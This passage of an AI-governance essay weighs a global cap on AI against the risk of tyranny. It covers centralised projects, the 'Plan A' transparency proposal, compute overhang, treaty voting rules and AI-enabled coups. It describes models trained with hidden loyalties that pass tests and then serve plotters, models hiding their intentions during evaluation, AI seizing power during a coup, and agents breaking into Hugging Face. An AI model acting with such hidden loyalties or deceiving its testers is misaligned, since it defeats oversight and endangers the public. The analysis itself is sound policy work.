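A monopoly could also arise without a treaty. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes an imaginary case in which a US company's AI learns to do AI research as well as people. The US government, afraid that China will overtake it, merges all American AI development into a single project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the president might be able to do this under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. By taking up most of the available chips, the government could in effect ban large training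 runs elsewhere without nationalising any company. It is disputed whether the law allows this.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for such a project. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each new model. One team would measure the risks and another would manage them, and staff could raise objections through a representative who kept their names secret. Either the leadership or the technical staff could call an emergency pause. These rules would protect better against accidents than against a government that used a model that works as intended against its opponents, although Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to prepare for an attempt to seize power from inside.

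The board would also depend on Congress, but MAGIC would have no parliament above it. Its member governments would have to oversee it, although they would have the most to gain from its AI. The simplest safeguard is to forbid the authority from developing advanced AI at all. MIRI's ban would come close to this while it lasted, but researchers would have no stronger models to study, and governments would have none to use in defending against a model that someone built in secret.

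### Keeping many companies and countries near the frontier

Plan A tries to prevent a monopoly by helping others catch up. A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, would make nearly all AI research public, including code and experiments. The weights and some of the training data would stay secret. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models.

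Openness is mainly meant to improve regulation. At present the people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that built it, so officials must rely on experts with a conflict of interest. Openness would also make it much harder to give a model a hidden loyalty, such as an instruction to favour its maker or a government in a crisis. American and Chinese monitors would record every step of training, and the public could look for anything suspicious. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* concedes that the two governments could collude to defeat this safeguard. Companies would also have less reason to race for better methods, because their rivals would get those methods immediately.

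Secret projects would also get methods from open research. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* very roughly estimates that 67 percent of progress in methods would leak under full openness. The figure would be 47 percent if research took place behind a security barrier that let out only edited reports, model weights and researchers. Most of that leakage would come from researchers remembering the methods. If they could not leave or send out information, the figure would be 14 percent. The limit on data leaving the research data centres, about one megabyte per second, would not fully protect model weights. At that rate, someone could copy out a one-terabyte model, about the size of today's largest open models, in 12 days if nobody noticed. Openness might also lead companies to avoid safety tests that could embarrass them publicly.

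Critics object that governments could keep the controls and drop the protections. For example, Plan A lets people use some models without the data centre keeping a record of their conversations. But by one critic's account, the plan allows full protection on only about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and allows up to 100 billion with no such protection. The threat to destroy data centres backs the limits on AI, but nothing comparable would stop a government from reading the conversations. Any group of governments strong enough to carry out Plan A could also carry out a version that gave them more power, and would have a reason to prefer it.

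Plan A's defenders reply that several governments with advanced AI, some of them democracies, are much less dangerous than one dictator, and that most other plans have the same weakness. This is a fair defence of spreading the technology but a weaker one of relying on transparency, because openness is one of the protections that governments could drop. A complete halt would give governments less to abuse, because nobody would have the stronger AI.

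Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out a drawback of spreading the technology, which is that every company or country that catches up is one more that could break the deal. Spreading it also complicates the threat that holds the deal together. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would probably be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could not then stop a European project without China's help, and Europe and China could break the deal together.

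In Plan A, the United States' share of the world's AI computing power falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040. China's share rises from 8 to 20 percent, and everyone else's from 12 to 45 percent. Forethought worries that if the deal then collapsed, China would have a much better chance of winning the race, which could lead to a single global dictator. It still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI taking over by more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

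### Temporary bans that lasted

In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He argued that temporary bans on technology tend to be either short or indefinite. Germany's three-month halt to some nuclear power plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a complete phase-out. Bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit have lasted for decades in many countries. Regulation can have a similar effect without a formal ban, as with American nuclear power, whose capacity has barely grown since 1990.

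His examples show that a temporary ban can last, but not that it usually will. Germany had already decided in 2002 to close its reactors and had postponed the closures only months before Fukushima. Another of his cases, the 1958 halt to nuclear tests, broke down when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. A treaty made part of the halt permanent two years later.

He also lists bans that ended quickly. Biologists agreed in 1974 to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them after agreeing on ways to contain the resulting organisms. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous, then started again in 2017 with a new review procedure. In both cases, researchers could meet the conditions for resuming with methods they already had.

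### When AI would count as safe

There may be no such achievable condition for AI. Matthew Barnett thinks that if governments demanded proof that a model was safe, developers probably could not provide it for decades, perhaps even centuries, because a model might hide its intentions during tests. The best evidence about how to control very capable models would come from studying models that were nearly as capable, but a strict cap would prevent anyone from training them.

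A treaty could require something less than proof. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests watching whether methods for reducing deception, cheating and other misbehaviour keep working as models get bigger. Governments could agree in advance on how well the methods had to work and for how long. A clear standard would make it harder to change the requirements later, but developers would try to pass the chosen tests, and a model could pass them and still be dangerous. Leaving the decision to a council avoids that problem but allows a nervous or self-interested member to refuse indefinitely to lift the cap.

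The officials who decide when to lift the cap would also have a personal reason to wait. People would blame them if they lifted it and a disaster followed, but few would blame them for medicines that were never invented because the cap stayed in place. Pressure from people who wanted those medicines could still become very strong, especially if the danger seemed remote.

### The compute overhang

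A long cap can make its own ending more dangerous. While it lasts, companies may accumulate chips and researchers may find methods that nobody is allowed to use. When it ends, developers can use them all at once, and AI may advance as much in months as it otherwise would have in several years. This stored-up potential is called a compute overhang. Matthew Barnett argues that governments would see the jump coming and extend the cap to avoid it, which would make the overhang larger.

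Forethought works out how large it could be in Plan A. The plan stops most progress in methods around 2030, just before AI could begin improving itself very rapidly in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Computing power keeps growing, by about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A's own estimate is that ten times as much computing power would make the explosion about five times faster. So if computing power grows by a factor of G,

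speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ G).

By 2033 G is 100 and the speed-up is 25, so an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks. By 2040 G is 10,000 and the speed-up is about 600, so the same explosion would take less than a day. Someone who broke the deal could also use every method that governments had judged too dangerous.

This matters less if the risk would be high without a deal. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster changes little. But if a chip shortage would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the stored computing power could make things much worse.

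Plan A relies on the threat of mutual destruction to keep either side from cheating. As Forethought describes it, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and nearly all Chinese ones would be in Canada, where the United States could. The chips would also need regular coded permission from the other side to keep running. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would then lose its own. It would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to prevent the United States from quickly rebuilding, and by then such factories and robots would make up most of the economy on both sides. Forethought suggests that AI systems could carry out the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm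 could lead them to destroy much of the world's industry.

Forethought leans towards the alternative, which is to stop building chips and factories and let methods improve slowly. This would leave much less unused computing power, and governments could switch to adding chips later. Switching the other way would mean destroying expensive data centres, which is a serious problem for a plan that Rodriguez and Cox describe as "keeping the whole thing reversible". But large models that write out their reasoning are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in a form people cannot read, and better methods are easier to steal than chips. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall.

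MIRI's draft would reduce the overhang by restricting research and allowing limits on chip production. The overhang would still be large from the start, because the biggest training runs of 2025 used far more compute than the draft would allow.

### Votes, expiry dates and withdrawal

Many of these dangers depend on what happens when the United States and China disagree. Requiring both countries' votes prevents one kind of abuse but allows another.

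| Decision | If both powers must agree | If either power can decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Punish a violator | Either can protect itself or an ally | Either can punish an innocent rival |
| Approve a training run | Either can block a competitor | Either can approve its own dangerous project |
| Give a company its chips back | Either can keep an innocent company shut down | Either can rescue a violator |
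| Lift the cap | Either can make it permanent | Either can end it too soon |

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows one way to stop a veto from shielding a violator. If a party to the deal complained that Iran had broken it, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections. An AI treaty could stop chip exports to an accused country unless the council voted to continue them. But the rule gives the accuser great power. The United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and most of the Security Council rejected its right to do so.

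The sanctions on Iraq show the danger of a measure that continues until everyone agrees to end it. They had no expiry date, and the United States could veto their removal. In 1997 its secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said it would not agree to lift them even if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. That gave Iraq much less reason to cooperate, and most of the sanctions lasted until after the invasion of 2003. An AI treaty could reduce this danger by allowing penalties only for breaking its rules and requiring members to end them once the violation stopped. A country would then know that it could gain by complying. But this narrow mandate would prevent the authority from using chips as leverage over other dangers, such as biological weapons.

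An expiry date changes which side has to win the vote. Suppose the two powers review the cap every five years, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of wanting to keep it. If both must vote to renew it, the chance that it survives five reviews is

(0.8 × 0.8)^5 ≈ 11 percent.

If both must vote to lift it, the chance is

(1 − 0.2 × 0.2)^5 ≈ 82 percent.

Real governments' views would not be independent from one review to the next, but the voting rule could still matter as much as those views. Renewal votes are the better protection against a permanent cap, but they also let each power demand favours for its vote, and both powers may prepare to race as a vote approaches.

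A sudden expiry would also release the whole overhang at once. A treaty could avoid this by raising the limit in steps if a renewal vote failed. If the limit rose tenfold each year, it would take three years to go from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and inspectors could check for problems at each step. But the authority would need enough power to enforce those steps after at least one of its most important members had stopped supporting the cap.

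A right to withdraw protects countries if the wrong people gain control of the authority, but it also lets a country that wants to break the cap leave. MIRI's draft addresses this by making a departing country give up its large clusters, which leaves an honest country with little protection. A small state that left because the two powers were bullying it would also lose its chips. The treaty could instead let a departing country keep its chips as long as it continued to admit inspectors. The country would escape the council's other demands, and the inspectors could still check for forbidden training. If it later expelled them, the remaining members would have to choose between accepting the risk and using force.

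## Whether the world without a cap is safer from tyranny

Even a well-designed authority would carry some risk of tyranny. That is a reason to reject a cap only if the risk would be lower without one. Advanced AI could also help a few people take and keep power.

### MIRI's reply on authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny than their proposed agreement is. If a developer built a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted, the owners could have economic, military or technological power that nobody could match. The developer would probably be a private company, perhaps working with a government, and the public would have little say. Control would rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals", and little would stop them from making their rule permanent. A ban would prevent this while it lasted and give governments time to decide who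 should control such a system.

The figure of one to ten people is a guess. Today the head of an AI company answers to a board, investors and courts, and in June 2026 the White House got OpenAI to hold back a model. But these checks depend on people carrying out the decisions of boards, judges and officials. If an AI were stronger than the police and the army, the people whose instructions it followed could ignore everyone else.

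A small group could get that far only if its AI pulled well ahead of everyone else's. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that this could happen if AI began to improve itself very quickly. The first project to build human-level AI would then determine what happened to the world. It could choose to give power back, for example by publishing the model's weights or handing them to political leaders, but nothing would force it to. Whether one project could get so far ahead depends on how fast the progress is, how long it lasts and whether rivals can keep up. Today's leading developers are only months apart, but if AI research sped up tenfold, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

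MIRI's reply has two limits. First, a cap postpones superintelligence, so a few people might still end up in control after the cap ends unless governments have built better institutions by then. Second, MIRI expects that nobody could control a superintelligence built with today's methods, in which case no human could use one to become a tyrant. The reply therefore matters most to readers who are more optimistic than MIRI about controlling AI.

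### How a few people could use AI to take power

Seizing power by force has always required many helpers, and helpers can refuse. When hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI able to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would make such helpers unnecessary, and describes three ways a small group could exploit this.

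As AI takes over government and military jobs, a leader can openly insist that it obey them personally rather than the law. A president might order the army's AI systems to follow presidential commands without exception, and dismiss the officers who object.

**Hidden loyalty.** A company's head, a few of its engineers or a foreign spy could train a model to behave normally in tests but take their side at a decisive moment. Armed forces and ministries might use the model for years without noticing. If it also helped to train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them without further tampering.

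The leaders of an AI project could keep its best model to themselves. They could run huge numbers of copies of it to plan a coup, find weaknesses in military computers or design weapons, while nobody else had an AI good enough to detect the plot.

With this kind of help, a group might turn the existing armed forces against the government or build its own force. An elected leader might instead gradually dismantle courts and elections, using AI to replace officials who would have resisted.

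These arguments concern AI that does not fully exist yet, since armies still depend on people. Much of what Davidson and colleagues recommend would also work without a cap. Outside auditors could check AI models for hidden loyalties, developers could train them to refuse to help with a coup, and armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers. The risk of tyranny without a cap therefore depends on what else governments do.

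A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* added that an attempted coup would make it easier for AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI with the job, and could hardly have many people supervise it. So a human coup attempt could lead to an AI takeover, and a measure that prevents human takeovers may also prevent some AI takeovers.

A strict cap with no exceptions would stop AI from becoming much better at any of this. But if the authority had its own advanced laboratory, the law would give it exclusive access to AI above the cap.

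### States that become too strong or too weak

AI could also undermine free societies without a coup. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from the view of economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and protect rights, and society is strong enough to keep the state in check. They call a state that overpowers society a "despotic Leviathan" and one too weak to govern an "absent Leviathan".

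Human-level AI could push a country out of the corridor by making the state either too strong or too weak. A government could use it to analyse huge amounts of data in real time and predict what individuals would do, which no secret police has had enough staff to manage. It could also automate decisions that officials now make using their own judgement, and an automated system might apply a cruel rule every time, including when an official might have hesitated. Private groups with powerful AI could instead become better organised than the state and ignore its laws. If that led to disorder, people might welcome a strongman, so a state that is too weak can also end in tyranny.

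Workers could lose much of their political power too. Bullock and colleagues cite research in which Van Noort argues that factory employment helped democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. A strike has little effect if machines can do the strikers' jobs. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series, compares this with countries that depend on oil, where rulers have less need of educated, contented taxpayers because oil provides their income. Rulers whose income came from AI might similarly lose their reasons to look after the population, even if nobody planned a dictatorship.

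A cap would slow most of these changes but would not undo those that existing models make possible. Today's AI can transcribe calls, read messages and pick out critics of a government, and MIRI's draft would leave it in use. The monitoring needed to enforce the cap would also strengthen the state. A cap would therefore protect better against a sudden seizure of power than against a gradual increase in surveillance.

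### Many developers and better defences

Some critics of a cap take these dangers seriously but would address them differently. In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Quintin Pope called the concentration of power the biggest threat from AI. According to the summary of his argument in *Pause For Thought*, AI may be more loyal to the powerful than human followers are, and it lets them turn money and political power into intelligence more efficiently. Pope would support rules that help small laboratories catch up or that restrict uses of AI that concentrate power, but he would oppose leaving AI to a few large companies on the theory that those companies are safer.

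Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a broader programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that protect everyone without putting anyone in charge. Examples include air filters and quick tests to limit pandemics, software that is much harder to hack, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin added legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI that does harm. If that proved too weak, he would accept a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one country's chips and spare its rival's. This protects against favouritism better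 than separate licences would, though any one of the three bodies could stop all the chips by refusing to sign. His proposal also shows that someone can favour decentralised technology and still support a temporary global limit.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree more with supporters of a cap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, since these concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one safeguard fails. They would rather make society resilient through better defences, reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and competition. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary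 technology.

The prediction of slow change looks weaker now that models help design their successors. Slow adoption also gives little protection against AI that acts without permission. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without waiting for any organisation to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the remedy for a break-in is better security.

Scher and colleagues doubt that better defences would be enough, because some attacks may stay cheaper than any defence and defenders may need time to catch up. They add that a superintelligence might invent kinds of weapon nobody has thought to prepare for.

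The time gap is the strongest of these points. The first Covid-19 vaccines took a record time of about 11 months to develop and get approved, but the virus had spread around the world within weeks. Buterin's air filters would help because they work against viruses not yet identified, but they only protect buildings that already have them, and installing them everywhere would take years. Someone would have to keep the most dangerous models out of circulation in the meantime, so a defensive strategy may itself need a temporary limit on AI or a temporary monopoly.

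The threat of liability can make a company careful about harms it could afford to pay for, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Courts also can't restrain people who have already taken over the government.

Competition protects against tyranny best when the danger is exclusive access to AI, because rivals with similar AI could expose a plot or resist it. It also makes a model's hidden loyalty less useful if different suppliers check each other's models. It does much less to stop a government from ordering every supplier to obey it. Each additional developer might also lose control of its AI or let a terrorist use it, so a policy that lowers the risk of tyranny may raise the risk of catastrophe.

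### A formula for the comparison

Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe without a cap, and p′ the chance with one. Let q be the chance of lasting tyranny without a cap, and t the chance with one. If C is the loss from a catastrophe and T the loss from a tyranny, a cap is worth having when

(p − p′) × C > (t − q) × T.

The left side is the expected harm the cap prevents, and the right side is the expected harm from the tyranny it adds. MIRI believes t is smaller than q, which would make the right side negative and mean that the cap reduces both dangers. For a temporary cap, p′ and t have to include whatever happens after it ends.

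In September 2023, in the discussion under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose put the chance of tyranny at "ballpark 30-40%" if efforts to impose a global pause worked. Belrose estimated the chance of catastrophe from a failure to align AI at only 1 to 2 percent, and so concluded that tyranny would be the main effect of a pause that governments enforced.

David Manheim, who had argued for international regulation, objected that this estimate did not specify the kind of enforcement. A new global body with its own soldiers differs greatly from an ordinary treaty with inspections. Belrose answered that the estimate included some chance that an ordinary treaty would be enough, but that a pause would very likely need global governance.

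The table compares Belrose's figure with two higher estimates of the risk from AI. It assumes that a cap would prevent 80 percent of that risk and that a catastrophe and a lasting tyranny are equally bad. The last column sets t at 35 percent, the middle of Belrose's range.

| Chance of AI catastrophe without a cap | With a cap | Rise in tyranny risk at which a cap breaks even | If t is 35%, a cap is worth having when q is |
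|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (Belrose) | 0.3% | 1.2 points | above 33.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 8 points | above 27% |
| 95% (near-certainty) | 19% | 76 points | anything |

If q is zero, Belrose's figures make the added risk of tyranny about 29 times as bad as the risk of catastrophe that the cap removes. Even if the risk from AI is 10 percent, the cap is still not worth having. Scher and colleagues say that a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a global halt, but that follows only if the halt adds less than about 8 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If it adds Belrose's 35 points, the risk from AI would have to be above 44 percent to justify a cap.

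### The case for near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are far above 44 percent, and the table uses 95 percent for their view. On the book's website, *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* argues that people know so little about controlling superintelligence that "it doesn't matter who's in charge". Even a careful international laboratory might fail. If its safety tests had gone wrong three times, its staff might go ahead the fourth time because another delay would be embarrassing.

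If they are right, almost any tyranny is worth risking. A cap would pass the test even if it made lasting tyranny 75 percentage points more likely, so their case hardly depends on how governments would enforce it. Yudkowsky (2026) still discusses enforcement in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He accepts that a ban rests on force, including air strikes on illegal data centres if diplomacy fails, but wants that force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". People can live with tax law because they know how to stay out of prison. Predictable force would make the authority less arbitrary but not necessarily fair, since he admits that predictable laws can still be very unjust.

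Yudkowsky also thinks a ban has to apply everywhere. He argues that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5 percent of people. On this view, a cap that fails to cover much of the research leaves p′ almost equal to p, so it would bring very little benefit to weigh against any tyranny it caused. That is why he accepts strong enforcement.

The near-certainty is the weakest part of the case. According to a review in Lawfare, it depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. A reader who is unsure about all three might still put the risk from AI at 10 or 20 percent, but would then have to take the risk of tyranny seriously.

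### What the authority would be like

For people between the two extremes, the result depends mostly on how much a cap would add to the risk of tyranny. Caplan guesses that the chance of a totalitarian world government is 0.1 percent if countries stay independent and 25 percent if they merge into one. His guesses cover a thousand years, but they can roughly illustrate how much the design of the authority matters.

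If q is zero and t is 25 percent, a cap is worth having only if the risk from AI is above 31 percent. If t is 0.1 percent, a cap is worth having even at Belrose's estimate of the risk from AI, because it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by only 0.1. Belrose and MIRI disagree greatly about how dangerous AI is, but on these two measures alone, both could support a cap that left countries independent.

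Belrose would reply that nobody could enforce such a cap. Scott Alexander takes almost the opposite view in *Pause For Thought* and thinks it silly to worry about world dictatorship here. Treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because the treaties don't work, and he expects people to stop supporting a ban once it interferes with their laptops.

Public opinion might not remain an obstacle, however. The Intelligence Curse predicts that centralised control of AI, politically impossible today, could become possible after an AI disaster, because governments have often used catastrophes to take more power. A frightened public might accept an authority that it would reject now. This is a reason to agree on limits to the authority's powers before a crisis, while critics still have enough influence to insist on them.

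### The risk that critics leave out

Belrose compares the tyranny that a pause might cause with the catastrophe it might prevent, but gives no figure for q, the chance of tyranny without a pause. Belrose's essay does, however, recommend Pope's, whose title begins "AI is centralizing by default". If that is true, some of the 30 to 40 percent risk of tyranny would exist even without a pause.

Including q would not necessarily change Belrose's mind. If q were 20 percent, the pause would raise the chance of tyranny by 15 points instead of 35, which is still far more than 1.2. But q can easily change the answer for someone with less extreme views. Suppose the risk from AI is 10 percent and the chance of tyranny with a cap is 15 percent. If q is zero, the cap raises the chance of tyranny by 15 points to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 8, so it fails the test. If q is 10 percent, the cap raises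 the chance of tyranny by only 5 points and passes.

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate q. Davidson and colleagues explain how AI could help someone seize power, but their explanation doesn't establish how likely that is. Supporters of a cap can also make the mistake of assuming it would remove all of q. Some of q comes from ordinary dictators, surveillance with existing models, and whoever builds superintelligence after the cap ends, and these risks belong in t as well.

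Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly be uncontrollable should also put q low, because p and q are chances of separate outcomes and can't add up to more than 100 percent. If the chance of catastrophe without a cap is 95 percent, the chance of a tyranny that people survive to live under is at most 5 percent. MIRI's warning about one to ten people is most persuasive to someone who thinks developers will probably succeed in controlling AI, since extinction is then less likely and it matters more who gives the AI its instructions.

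### Unequal losses, failed caps and other dangers

The table treats a lasting tyranny as equal in harm to an AI catastrophe, but people may reasonably disagree. Extinction is final, whereas people under a tyranny are still alive, may find much of their lives worth living and might one day be free. If tyranny is half as bad, a cap that cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 2 percent is worth having as long as it raises the risk of tyranny by less than 16 percentage points. Someone who fears that a permanent regime would torture its subjects might think tyranny worse than extinction, and would then accept only an increase of less than 8 points.

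Governments might also try to impose a cap and fail. If s is the chance that they succeed and F is the harm done by a failed attempt, the test becomes

s × [(p − p′) × C − (t − q) × T] > (1 − s) × F.

If a failed attempt does no harm, F is zero and s doesn't affect whether trying is worthwhile, because a cap that never takes effect brings neither the safety nor the tyranny. Belrose expects failure to do harm, by moving research to less careful countries and causing sudden jumps in capability when the pause ends. Suppose a successful cap would lower the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points and add no risk of tyranny, but the chance of success is only 20 percent. Trying is then worthwhile only if failure would raise the risk of catastrophe by less than 2 points. For someone who thinks a global cap is very unlikely to work, the harm from a failed attempt matters more than any effect on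 tyranny.

Finally, the formula leaves out dangers that AI could help prevent. Alexander wrote in 2023 that AI had about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world. But if the world never got advanced AI, he saw at least a 50 percent chance of death or serious decline within a century, through engineered diseases, economic stagnation or growing totalitarianism.

On those figures, a century-long cap would do more harm than good. Even if it removed all 20 points of AI risk, people would still face at least 50 points of risk from other dangers, without AI's help. A ten-year cap would need to remove only about a third of the AI risk to be worthwhile, because the 50 percent, if spread evenly over the century, amounts to about 7 percent per decade. The threshold is probably lower still, because Alexander expects the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical, and some of them would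 be less bad than extinction.
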